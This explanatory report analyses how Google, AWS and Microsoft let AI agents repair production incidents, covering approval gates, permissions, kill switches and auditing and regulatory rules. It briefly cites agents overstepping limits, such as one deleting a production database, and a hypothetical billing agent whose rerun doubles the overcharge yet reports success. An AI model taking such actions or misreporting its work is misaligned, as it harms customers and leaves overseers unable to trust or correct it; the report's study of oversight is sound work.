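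Google currently lets AI Operator act alone on minor incidents and requires approval for critical operations. Even a minor incident can need approval under the fifth step, because the risk assessment takes account of the time of day, other incidents, releases in progress and the service's *error budget*, which is how much more the service can fail before it misses its reliability target. In the act-or-ask rule, these conditions change either the chance that a fix is wrong or the harm a wrong fix would do, so it makes sense for approval to depend on them. Google has not published how Actus calculates the risk score, how high the score must be to require approval, or what separates a minor incident from a critical operation.

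By the time an engineer approves the drain, the other cells may be full. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't mention whether Actus repeats its checks after an approval. Repeating them would protect against the kind of outdated check that started AWS's October 2025 outage.

AI Operator, like the ITBench benchmark, counts a fix as successful if the alert clears. That check is good enough for a drain, but not for a rollback that might remove a security patch.

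If AI Operator can't find the cause, or the incident is outside its limits, it hands over to an engineer and posts the full history of its investigation. The engineer can also follow its reasoning while it works and redirect it. This gives her some of the context, but not the practice, that Bainbridge thought people lack when they take over from automation.

### Identities, rate limits and the Red Button

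Google gives each agent its own identity and grants it permissions only when it needs them for a task, rather than letting it use the standing permissions of the engineers who built it. Production tools can therefore distinguish agents from people and reserve some actions for people, and the logs show which agent did what. Kiro had no such separation in the Cost Explorer outage.

Google also wants its tools to be safe no matter who uses them. An agent can't drain a cell by running a script directly. It has to go through the control software, which applies the same capacity check to requests from people and agents. Checking people's requests matters because people started several of the worst outages described so far. Such checks can also fail, as Facebook's audit system did in 2021.

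Each agent has a rate limit, and automatic *circuit breakers* cut it off if it gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources. But agents that stay within their own limits can still cause a failure together. Suppose 20 equal cells each run at 80% of capacity. Their traffic would just fit into 16 cells, so Google could drain four, but draining a fifth would overload the rest. If five agents each drain one cell at the same moment, the service fails, even though each drain would have been safe alone. Actus can prevent this because it checks for concurrent actions and enforces limits across all agents.

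Engineers also have what Google calls a "Red Button", which can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw all agents' authority to act without approval. Withdrawing authority is probably the most useful in a large and confusing outage, because the agents can still investigate and propose fixes. Pausing is riskier, since an agent stopped halfway through a change may leave the system in an unplanned state. The button also has to work when the usual networks and logins have failed.

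Delta Air Lines has built an automatic switch that blocks traffic to an agent at the airline's gateway within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). An automatic switch is faster than a person, but it can only react to problems that the evaluation detects.

### How an agent earns more authority at Google

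At first, a Google agent needs approval for every change. Before it can act alone on a type of incident, it has to perform well on what Google calls "Golden data", a set of past incidents for which human experts have verified the right response. Google also tests its agents every night on recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and ordinary software grades the proposed fix. The fix counts as correct only if it matches the verified one exactly, including the program and version, so "Roll back the release" would fail because it names neither.

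Experts can't check every incident, so Google has two lower grades of data. Software labels the "Bronze" incidents by simple rules. It also labels the "Silver" incidents, but Google compares a sample of those labels with experts' labels and uses the difference to correct the scores. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe this as separating true precision from observed precision. If 2% of the labels are wrong, an agent that never makes a mistake will appear to be wrong about 2% of the time. That hardly matters for rollbacks, where the shop could accept a 20% error rate. But the limit for the database environment was 0.4%, so labeling errors would far outnumber the agent errors the shop needs to measure.

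Google requires "sustained, statistically significant success rates" before it promotes an agent, but gives no number. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, enough to make such a test meaningful. For common faults, Google might collect the 750 independent cases that the shop would need more than 60 years to see. Nightly tests on new incidents also address the problem of model changes, because Google can test a new version on recent cases before deploying it.

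Google's tests compare a proposed fix with the verified one, so they can't measure the side effects of a different fix. Google's description also doesn't mention weighting mistakes by the harm they would do. Without that weighting, restarting the wrong process would count the same as draining the busiest region. A good score therefore shows that the agent usually proposes what an expert would have done, and Google relies on Actus to contain the cases where it doesn't.

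Automation bias could also affect the labels. A tired engineer may accept the software's suggestion about which action ended an incident even if it is wrong, and her answer becomes part of the data Google uses to judge its agents. Google could find out how often this happens by having a second expert label some of the same incidents without seeing the suggestion.

### What Google has measured

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report two reductions in mean time to mitigate, though they don't say when the measurement starts. The first comes from Incident Hypothesis, a tool that suggests one likely cause and the next steps for checking it. The engineer still approves and carries out the repair. Google ran an A/B test, using the tool for some incidents and not others, and found that it cut mean time to mitigate by 10%.

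The second figure is a cut of roughly 44%, from Investigation Dashboards. This tool gathers the evidence for an incident on one screen and runs more than a hundred automatic checks written by Google's product teams. The 44% applies only to "supported incidents", which are probably the more familiar kinds, since somebody had to know what to check for. The paper doesn't mention an A/B test for this figure or give a baseline for the times. Engineers can also start repairs directly from the dashboard, so some of the time saved may come from that rather than from better diagnosis.

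Both figures measure how much AI helps an engineer find a fault, not how well AI Operator repairs one. If an outage at the shop normally lasts an hour, a 10% cut saves six minutes, or $6,000. Skipping a ten-minute wait for approval would save more, as long as the fix was right, so autonomous repair could have a larger benefit than any Google has reported, but Google hasn't published a figure for it. The paper's statement that AI Operator has "successfully run across thousands of incidents" doesn't show how well it repairs faults either, because an agent can run successfully and still propose the wrong fix. In one such case in the paper, AI Operator misdiagnosed the cause and failed to end the incident. A language model then criticised its reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

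### AWS Ops Agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has moved more cautiously. In December 2025, it advised customers to give its new DevOps Agent read-only permissions. When AWS (2026) made the product generally available on 31 March 2026, it advertised an agent that "resolves and proactively prevents incidents", but people still had to make the changes. That changed on 25 August, when AWS introduced *directed actions*, which the agent performs when a person explicitly asks it to. Directed actions that create or modify resources are off by default, according to *What's new*, the product's change log. In December 2026, AWS expanded the product and renamed it AWS Ops Agent.

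The agent still investigates alerts without being asked, and AWS says the agent's plans include steps to fix the fault, check that the fix worked and reverse it if necessary. If the fault is in the customer's code, the agent writes instructions for a coding agent such as Kiro. During an investigation, it may run its own programs in a sandbox that blocks any call that would change the customer's resources.

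In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested directed actions three days after AWS released them, using two faults from an AWS demonstration. In the first, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent diagnosed the fault and proposed restoring the rule, but couldn't do so itself because that operation wasn't on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval and, once Takayama gave it, added the route and restored the application.

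Three separate limits apply to such a change:

- The customer gives the agent a role, which sets the most it can ever do. AWS's ready-made role is broad and leaves out little except the services that manage identities and credentials.
- After each approval, the agent gets temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation and resources, and only if the operation is on AWS's list.
- The agent refuses some operations even if the role allows them and a person has approved them. It won't delete resources such as servers, storage buckets or database tables. It also won't alter the permission boundaries that constrain it, or hand a role to another service, because that could widen its powers indirectly.

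The refusal to delete is a sensible response to the evidence about approvers, because it means an engineer who absent-mindedly approves a deletion does no damage. To delete the shop's database environment, she has to use her own credentials. This slows the repair, but deleting the environment is seldom the only fix.

Modifications can also cause data loss. Shortening how long a database keeps its backups would count as a modification, and whether the agent could do that depends on AWS's list. The refusals apply only to this agent, so they don't cover a coding agent that runs with an engineer's own permissions, as Kiro did in the Cost Explorer outage.

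Approved changes can also fail because the agent's role has the wrong settings. On 14 October, AWS published a template that creates the role with the right settings, so that directed actions "no longer fail at credential time". Presumably, some customers had set up the role, turned on the feature and approved a change that then didn't run. A team that plans to rely on directed actions should test them with a harmless change before it needs them urgently.

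MarketBeat reports that AWS is also previewing *database branching*, which gives an agent an isolated version of a production database with the sensitive data masked. The shop could use a branch to rehearse more dangerous repairs, such as rebuilding its database environment, on something close to the real data.

### The Kiro team's triage agent

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of an agent used by an Amazon engineering team. The team runs the servers that pass requests from Kiro users to the language models behind it. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to either a bug in production or a shortage of capacity. The on-call engineer read the evidence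 and had to decide whether to escalate the problem or have the bug fixed.

The agent handles about 250 investigations a month, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. Its access to AWS accounts is read-only. The team doesn't let it resolve tickets, change their severity or hold administrator rights. It can draft code fixes and new alarm thresholds, but a person must review them before they go live.

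Humans have reason to keep control of severity and ticket closure, even though neither changes the production system. Severity often determines whether anybody gets woken up, and an agent that wrongly downgrades a serious incident or closes its ticket can prolong an outage.

The 96.9% figure offers limited reassurance because it measures the share of calls rather than the harm they could do. The remaining 3.1% is about one call in 32, and PocketOS's agent deleted the production database with a single call. The Kiro team's protection comes from the narrow range of things those remaining calls can do. Somarouthu describes reads as safe and reversible. That is mostly true with read-only credentials, but it wasn't for the agents with full rights in the InfraBench tests.

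The agent can do work that few engineers would attempt in the middle of the night. In one incident, a fault seemed to affect a whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two groups of servers, which revealed a hidden bug in another system. A wrong analysis would have wasted some time but could not have broken anything.

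For hard judgement calls, the system queries models from three providers. Differing answers are a useful warning, and the system responds by gathering more evidence. Wan and colleagues found that models from different developers often fail on the same tasks, so matching answers are weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

The team also stores each correction an engineer makes and includes it in every later session. This is efficient, but it can also spread errors. Somarouthu admits that the software for capturing corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. A passing remark saved as a permanent instruction could misdirect hundreds of investigations before anyone traces the cause. New instructions for an agent therefore need the same review as new code.

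### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft gives its customers more freedom than Amazon does. Its Azure SRE Agent diagnoses a fault, chooses an action, checks that it has permission, proposes or carries out the action, and verifies the result. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings that determine whether the agent waits for a person's approval. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent makes the change and reports it afterwards.

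Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and makes it the default for new agents. But a customer who wants the agent to respond to incidents also creates a response plan, which defaults to Autonomous. The plan's setting overrides the agent's. A team that sees "Review" in its agent's settings could therefore wrongly assume that nothing will change without its approval. Teams should check the mode of every plan.

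The same order of priority means the agent-wide setting won't work as an off switch. If an engineer changes it to Review during an outage, a plan or scheduled task set to Autonomous keeps that mode. Google's Red Button, by contrast, can withdraw the authority to act alone from all agents at once.

#### Actions that Review mode doesn't gate

Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a service or running a command on a Kubernetes cluster. The agent can still send emails, post to Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without asking. To require approval for these, customers have to set separate rules, which can allow a particular tool, deny it or make the agent ask first. They can also add their own checks, which run before or after the agent uses a tool.

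This division follows Microsoft's product boundaries more closely than it follows risk. In Review mode, the agent needs approval to restart a process, but it can email every customer that their payment has failed, or include customer data in an outside query, without approval. The shop should first list every tool that sends something outside the company and set those tools to "ask", whatever mode the agent is in.

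The modes also don't distinguish between kinds of fix. A response plan in Autonomous mode allows deleting a database as freely as restarting a process, if the agent has permission for both. To treat the two differently, the customer has to restrict the agent's permissions or write a rule for the tool.

#### Borrowed permissions

If Azure rejects a command because the agent lacks permission, the approver may see a button labelled "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action". Microsoft says pressing it lets the agent rerun the command with the approver's own credentials. The log records who authorised it.

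This is convenient when an outage reveals that the agent lacks a permission it needs. It also weakens the most dependable control, because the shop may have denied the agent access to the customer database on purpose, and an administrator could override that with one click. The prompt names the scope of the access, but Microsoft's example, management.azure.com, is the address of Azure's general management interface and doesn't identify a database. AWS instead uses approval to restrict the agent's permissions to a single operation, which is safer for dangerous fixes.

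| | Google's AI Operator | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes without approval | In minor incidents | None to AWS resources | In Autonomous mode |
| Whose permissions it uses | Its own, granted for each task | Temporary ones for the approved operation | Its own, or the approver's if she grants them |
| Deleting a database | Google's paper doesn't discuss it | Refuses, even with approval | Depends on its permissions, mode and tool rules |
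| When an approval becomes necessary | Actus finds a raised risk | Always | The customer has chosen Review mode or set a rule |

#### Two to four weeks of watching

Microsoft suggests watching the agent's recommendations in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the cases that customers find they always approve. This is practical advice for restarts, and perhaps for rollbacks, where the shop needed only 14 varied and error-free examples, but a month provides far too few examples for anything more dangerous.

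Whether reviewers always approve the agent's proposals is also a bad test, because reviewers with approval fatigue do the same. The shop should decide based on what happened after each approval and whether the agent's diagnosis was correct. It could also plant a few harmful proposals during those weeks to see whether reviewers catch them.

Microsoft's sample prompt shows why an engineer might approve a restart too easily. It names the service, gives high memory use as the reason it is slow, and includes a useful warning that a restart may interrupt it for 30 to 60 seconds. But it lacks the measurements and log of earlier steps that helped approvers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

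### Autonomous repair of a cloud network

The boldest claims come from a Microsoft engineer, whose paper *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a major cloud provider's routers, switches, firewalls and load balancers, often with nobody involved.

The system splits each repair among four agents. An intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system can handle it. A planning agent picks the likely cause and writes a plan, including what counts as success and when to give up. An execution agent locks the device, records its state and makes the changes one at a time. A verification agent then checks the device, watches for a relapse during a set period, and starts a rollback if something is wrong.

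The plans come from playbooks that the system derives from watching engineers work. The company tests each playbook against past incidents before using it. The software calculates which customers a failed action would harm and whether other devices could carry the load. It blocks any action whose blast radius is too large and passes it to a person. Every action must be reversible, which is realistic for network settings because the software can save and restore them, but not for payments.

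Malik also uses five levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 4, but they don't match Google's. At Malik's level 2, the agent acts alone and a person reviews the action afterwards, while at Google's L2 a person has to approve it first. A company comparing two vendors' "level 2" agents needs to know which scale each vendor is using.

An agent gains more authority only if it does well on several measures for long enough: how many incidents it resolves and how quickly, how many of its actions are unnecessary or wrong, and how often the system rolls back a change or a person overrules the agent. Demotion is automatic. An agent that fails too often on one type of incident loses authority for that type, and if failures rise overall, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Few of the other accounts describe demotion in such detail. Automatic demotion is a good idea for any company that lets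 agents act alone, but it works only for failures that somebody detects.

#### Ninety per cent of what?

Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents with "well-understood failure modes" on their own, in minutes instead of hours. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents or repairs, the length of the trial beyond "multiple months", or the share of all incidents that are well understood. If 40% of incidents are well understood, a 90% success rate means the agents resolve 36% of all incidents.

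Malik's paper also claims "zero critical incidents" without defining a critical incident. Even with a definition, a count of zero would mean little without the number of repairs, which the paper doesn't give. After 300 independent repairs with no critical incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which is too high to justify letting an agent rebuild the shop's database alone. After 300,000, it would be below 0.001%, far lower than the shop needs.

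The explanation of the zero is also narrower than the heading suggests. It says only that no potentially harmful action reached production "without appropriate verification", so a harmful action could have passed verification and reached production. Some wrong or failed actions clearly did reach production, because the paper also reports automatic rollbacks in a small percentage of attempts. Malik says the rollbacks all finished within the time allowed, but gives neither the percentage nor the time.

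Malik reports that "false positive" repairs occurred in less than 5% of cases and that none of them affected customers, but this is not a full estimate of *q*, the chance that a fix is wrong. The rules for promotion define a false positive as an unnecessary or incorrect action, while the results include only actions taken when none was needed. The reported figure would therefore leave out wrong repairs to devices that really were broken, the kind of mistake the shop most needs to know about.

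The system may still work well. Network repair is a promising use for autonomous agents because faults are frequent, many of them are alike, and spare devices can take over while an agent works. But while the paper is evidence that somebody has built and run such a system, it provides little evidence of how safe the system is.

### How much the companies' figures prove

Repair time can appear to drop sharply even if an agent saves no time. Suppose engineers handle 1,000 incidents. Each of the 800 easy ones takes five minutes and each of the 200 hard ones takes two hours, for an average of 28 minutes. The company then gives the easy ones to an agent, which also takes five minutes each. The agent's average is 82% below the engineers' old average, although every incident takes as long as before. The engineers' average rises from 28 minutes to two hours, so they appear to have become slower.

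Malik's comparison may have this problem, because the paper doesn't report whether the slower human repairs were of the same kinds. Google's 44% figure may have it too, depending on what Google compared the supported incidents with. The 10% figure doesn't have it if Google assigned the tool at random, because the easy incidents would then be spread over both groups.

Vendors also choose which results to publish. AWS reports that customers and partners who tried DevOps Agent before its release saw repair times fall by up to 75% and investigations run 80% faster, with 94% accuracy in finding root causes. "Up to 75%" is the best result, and could be true even if most customers saw no improvement. The 94% is hard to interpret because AWS doesn't explain who judged the diagnoses or which incidents they covered. The smallest improvement any of these companies reports comes from the only controlled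 test, which may not be a coincidence, although the products are too different to compare directly.

The companies' accounts of what their agents may do are more reliable than their accounts of how well the agents perform, because customers can check the limits themselves. Takayama confirmed within three days that AWS's agent asks before making a change and blocks unsupported changes. The shop could also test whether the agent refuses to delete data by asking it to remove an empty table from a test account. The shop cannot check a 90% resolution rate on somebody else's network in the same way.

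Google is in the best position to supply the missing data. It already stores a full record of every AI Operator run and compares the agent's actions with the ideal response. For each type of fix, it could publish how many times the agent acted alone, how many of those actions made matters worse, and how many proposals engineers rejected. It could also extend its A/B test to approval by sending a random half of the eligible restarts to an engineer and letting the agent carry out the rest alone. Google would then learn how many minutes approval adds and how many bad restarts it prevents.

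## Financial calculations and changes subject to audit or regulation

Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly describe agents that restore a service, and an engineer can usually tell within minutes whether the fix worked. A wrong correction to a bill can go unnoticed for weeks. Correcting a bill also changes financial records, so laws, card-industry rules and audit standards may apply. Most of these require effective controls and records showing that they work, but few require a person to approve each change.

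### A tax correction that charges everyone twice

Suppose the shop bills 10,000 customers one night for $50 each plus 10% tax. Each should pay $55, but somebody has entered the tax rate as 20%, so the billing program charges each customer $60, and together they overpay by $50,000.

An agent notices the wrong rate, changes it to 10% and reruns the program. The second run charges every customer the correct $55, but the agent has not reversed the first charges.

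| | Correct | After the first run | After the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales before tax | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tax | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Total charged | $550,000 | $600,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Excess | None | $50,000 | $600,000 |

The agent diagnosed the problem correctly and every new invoice is correct, but the fix made the overcharge twelve times as large. Every health check passes, and a test that the newest invoices use the right tax rate would also pass.

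By the act-or-ask rule's figures, waiting ten minutes for approval would have cost only $100. But an engineer might well have approved "correct the tax rate to 10% and rerun billing", because it sounds like the right fix. To know she should refuse it, she would have needed a dry run showing 10,000 new charges for orders that had already been charged.

### Reruns that don't repeat a charge

An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. "Set this customer's bill to $55" is idempotent, while "charge this customer $55" is not.

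Payment systems can make a charge idempotent by giving each request a key. Suppose a shop bills 10,000 customers, building each key from the customer's number and the billing date, and its program crashes after charging 4,000 of them. When the program restarts from the beginning, the card processor recognises the first 4,000 keys and returns the earlier results without charging those customers again. It then charges the remaining 6,000.

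In the tax example, if the key contains only the customer and the date, the processor treats the $55 request as a repeat of the $60 one. It rejects the request or returns the old result, so the customers are still overcharged by $50,000, and the agent may wrongly treat the charges as corrected. If the key also contains the amount or the run number, the processor treats the $55 request as new and charges everyone again.

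Leaving out the amount is safer, but neither key corrects the bills. To correct them, the shop needs a separate kind of request that specifies the original invoice and the refund amount. This request needs its own key, or a refund program that crashes halfway could refund the same customers twice.

Keys also work only as long as the processor stores them. If it deletes them after a few days, a rerun the following week can charge everyone again, so the shop should also keep its own permanent record of which orders it has billed.

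### Correcting the accounts and the payments

Accountants don't normally erase a wrong entry. They post a *reversing entry*, which cancels the original with equal and opposite amounts, and then post the correct one. For one customer, the entries would be:

| Entry | Customer's bill | Sales | Tax the shop owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoice | +$60 | +$50 | +$10 |
| Reversing entry | −$60 | −$50 | −$10 |
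| Correct invoice | +$55 | +$50 | +$5 |
| Result | $55 | $50 | $5 |

The agent left out the reversing entry. With all three entries, the accounts are correct and an auditor can still see the mistake, when the shop corrected it, and by how much.

The shop also has to return the money. It could refund each customer $60 and charge $55, or refund only $5. Refunding $5 moves $50,000 in total, while the full refund and new charge move $1.15 million. The new charges can also fail. If 2% of customers have an expired card or too little money, the shop has to pursue 200 people for a total of $11,000. It makes sense to reverse the whole invoice in the accounts but refund only the difference.

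Restoring last night's database would do neither, because the card processor and the customers' banks keep their own records of the payments. It would also erase the list of charged customers that the shop needs to issue refunds.

A filed tax return is just as hard to recall. If it includes the extra $100,000 of tax, the shop has to file a correction. Business customers may have used the wrong invoices in their own returns, so they need corrected ones.

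### Checks that can find the error

*Reconciliation* means comparing two records that should agree and explaining any difference. The shop might compare its billing total with the card processor's total and with its accounts. After the agent's rerun, all three show $1.15 million, because the processor and the accounts took their figures from the billing program. Their agreement proves only that no charge was lost between the systems. To find the error, the shop has to compare the bills with records the billing program didn't produce, such as the customers' orders.

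| Check | After the first run | After the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The billing program finished without an error | Pass | Pass |
| The newest invoices use 10% tax | Fail | Pass |
| Billing, card processor and accounts agree | Pass | Pass |
| Each order has exactly one invoice | Pass | Fail |
| The total equals the value of the orders plus 10% | $50,000 too high | $600,000 too high |

An agent that checks its work with only the first three tests will report complete success. The last two tests run in a few seconds and would have exposed the double billing.

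The timing of a review matters too. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes an AI system that estimated a company's monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the system didn't detect the change and failed to record that month's cost. Accountants caught the omission in a month-end comparison and adjusted for it the following month. That was soon enough for an internal estimate, but the shop's card payments go out within hours, so the shop needs to reconcile them while they are still on hold.

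### US rules on financial reporting

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a company listed in the US to assess every year its *internal control over financial reporting*, the procedures that keep its published accounts reliable. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on these controls. The auditor follows *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. A privately owned shop would be exempt, though its lenders or investors might ask for something similar.

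AS 2201 doesn't require a person to approve each change or billing run. The auditor assesses whether a control would prevent or detect a serious error if people operated it as intended, and whether they actually operate it that way. People who perform a control need the authority and competence to do it. The standard generally treats automated controls as less risky than manual ones if the company has effective general controls over its technology, such as limits on who can change a program.

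Automation can also make later audits cheaper. Once an auditor has tested a fully automated control, she may rely on it in later years without repeating the test, if the general controls still work and she verifies that the program hasn't changed. The PCAOB calls this *benchmarking*. The shop's billing program could qualify, but an agent is a poor candidate because the auditor can't assume it will behave as it did when she tested it. If the agent edits the billing program, the auditor has to test the program again before she can resume benchmarking it.

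One of the standard's examples, a program that calculates interest from a table of rates, is close to the shop's problem. Even if the program is unchanged, it can give wrong results because someone has altered the table. The shop therefore has to control who can edit its tax rates as carefully as who can edit its code.

The other example is a control that was designed for a file with only positive amounts and stops being effective when credits appear. Suppose the shop has a check that flags any transaction above $100. A $5,000 refund, recorded as −$5,000, would pass. An agent that issues its first batch of refunds could therefore bypass the check without changing it.

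#### Why a clean record isn't enough

Under AS 2201, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to stop an error, and on how large the error could be. A missing control can therefore be serious even if the shop's agent has never billed anyone twice. If there is a reasonable possibility that a material error would get through, the company has a *material weakness* and can't call its internal control effective. Billing one night's sales twice would overstate the shop's sales by $500,000. That may be too little to matter at a large company, but the auditor also considers how many transactions are exposed to the same weakness.

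The standard also ranks auditors' tests from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough. An agent's message that it has checked the totals is like an answer to an auditor's question, so the auditor would need to inspect the totals and preferably recalculate them.

Sarbanes-Oxley requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its reports and their responsibility for its controls. The law holds both officers accountable for the whole system but does not require either to approve individual changes, such as correcting a tax rate.

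### COSO's guidance on AI

Many US companies assess their controls against a framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO published guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026). The guidance covers agents that carry out multi-step tasks. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes such guidance from the framework, which COSO developed through a formal process to set authoritative expectations. A company can therefore use the guidance to design its controls, but following it doesn't prove that the controls work.

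COSO recommends that each AI tool have a named owner with the authority to change it. The people who configure a tool shouldn't also approve its output, and the amount of human checking should match the risk. Where mistakes would significantly affect the business or its legal position, COSO suggests keeping the AI's help separate from the authoritative decision.

One example in the guidance is an agent that matches accounting records. It posts a match automatically only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. Other matches go to a person, with enough context to judge them. More than one party must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then checks a sample of results. This is a sensible design for matching, but a confidence threshold alone would not have prevented the double billing, because the agent could have been 99% sure of the tax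 rate and been right.

Under COSO's guidance, a company is relying on AI if a manager approves entries using only the AI's output. The company must then keep evidence to the same standard as for any other financial control, including the prompt, the settings and the model version. If the manager repeats the match herself, for every item or a sample, the company doesn't count as relying on the AI and needs proportionately less evidence. The shop's finance manager therefore can't take the agent out of the audit just by approving its summary, and has to check the refunds against something else.

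### Automatic limits on stock-market orders

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which Knight Capital broke in 2012, requires automatic controls on individual transactions. A broker with direct access to a stock exchange must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or the broker's own capital limit, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

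A human approver couldn't do this for a system that sends thousands of orders a minute. The rule instead gives people other duties: surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them annually.

With narrow exceptions, the broker must also keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, criticises firms that relied on outside vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, let an exchange set their financial limits, or set unreasonable limits. By the same reasoning, a broker that let a vendor's agent choose its trading limits would probably break the rule, even if the limits were reasonable.

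The rule doesn't apply to an online shop, but the shop could copy its design. A check for duplicates would have blocked the agent's second run before any customer paid twice.

### Changes to systems that handle card payments

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Under requirement 6.5.1, a company that changes a production system within the standard's scope must record the reason for the change and its effect on security, test the change, have a way to return to a secure state if it fails, and document approval by "authorized parties".

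That phrase doesn't name a job or expressly exclude software, but somebody has to grant the authority, and an assessor will want to know who. The standard is more explicit about people when a company manually reviews its own code before release. Someone other than the author must do the review, and management must approve the result.

PCI DSS protects card data but doesn't require that customers be charged the right amount, so the shop could comply fully and still charge everyone twice. The standard matters more if the agent repairs the checkout page, where a careless change could expose card numbers.

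### DORA's rules for financial firms in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. It wouldn't cover the shop, but it would probably cover a card processor based in the EU.

DORA comes closest to requiring a separate approver. Under Article 17 of the European Union's technical standards for DORA, a firm must keep the functions that approve a change independent of those that request it and carry it out. This covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. The firm must also document and test each change, and prepare procedures for stopping it or recovering if it fails.

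The same article requires a firm to have procedures for documenting, reassessing and approving emergency changes after they are made. An agent could therefore roll back a release during an outage, provided the firm has adequate safeguards and an independent review afterwards. The billing rerun would be hard to justify this way because the shop can hold the payments until morning.

The European Union's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024) sets simpler requirements for some smaller firms, which must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes in a controlled way. Its requirement for changes does not separately mention independent functions.

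DORA's standards also require firms to identify who did what. Each staff member must have a unique account, systems must be uniquely identified too, and firms must limit shared accounts as far as possible. An agent with its own identity, like Google's, fits these rules much better than one that uses an engineer's account, as Kiro in effect did.

Malta's financial regulator encourages firms to have different people approve and implement changes and to test their rollback procedures, according to *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* by Aquilina (2026), who works there. For material changes, such as moving to the cloud or rebuilding a payment system, the regulator wants the firm's management body to approve the scope, budget and acceptable risk. The article mentions AI only as one of the new technologies whose risks firms should assess, so it doesn't settle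 how much an agent may do alone.

### When the EU's AI Act might apply

The EU's AI Act places additional duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including AI intended as a *safety component* in the management and operation of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Large cloud providers and data centres may count as critical digital infrastructure, but an online shop doesn't become critical infrastructure by renting servers from one.

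According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines define a system as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if it has another purpose but its failure would endanger them. The second criterion could cover an agent that nobody thinks of as a safety device.

How far it reaches into cloud operations is uncertain. Recital 55, part of the act's explanatory introduction, describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure's physical integrity or the health and safety of people and property. Its examples include fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An agent that restarts stateless processes is far from fitting this description, while one that controls a data centre's cooling is much closer. An agent that restores traffic after an outage may also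 be closer, since Facebook's engineers feared in 2021 that a sudden return of traffic could damage electrical equipment.

An exception also covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). An agent that only prepares a diagnosis for an engineer is more likely to qualify than one that changes the system. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. A cloud provider should therefore get legal advice on any agent that can affect physical equipment.

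If an agent is high-risk, Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the agent's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A separate article requires the company using the agent to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

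Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require human overseers to approve every action. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data. An agent could therefore act alone and still comply, if an overseer could follow what it was doing and intervene in time. The overseer would not have time to intervene if the agent deleted a database in a few seconds, so a high-risk agent that can do this would probably need an approval gate or an enforced delay.

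These duties don't apply yet. EU lawmakers have postponed them for this class of systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

### What each rule requires of people

| Rule | Applies to | Required of people | Role of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and AS 2201 | Companies listed in the US, and their auditors | Management assesses the controls; two senior officers certify | May perform controls if the company governs changes to it |
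| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with market access | The chief executive certifies the controls each year | Rejects oversized and duplicate orders |
| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | Systems that handle card data | Authorised parties approve changes | May test and document changes |
| DORA, Article 17 | Financial firms in the EU | Independent functions approve changes, after the event in emergencies | Not specified |
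| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, from December 2027 | People can understand, override and stop the system | May act without approval for each step |

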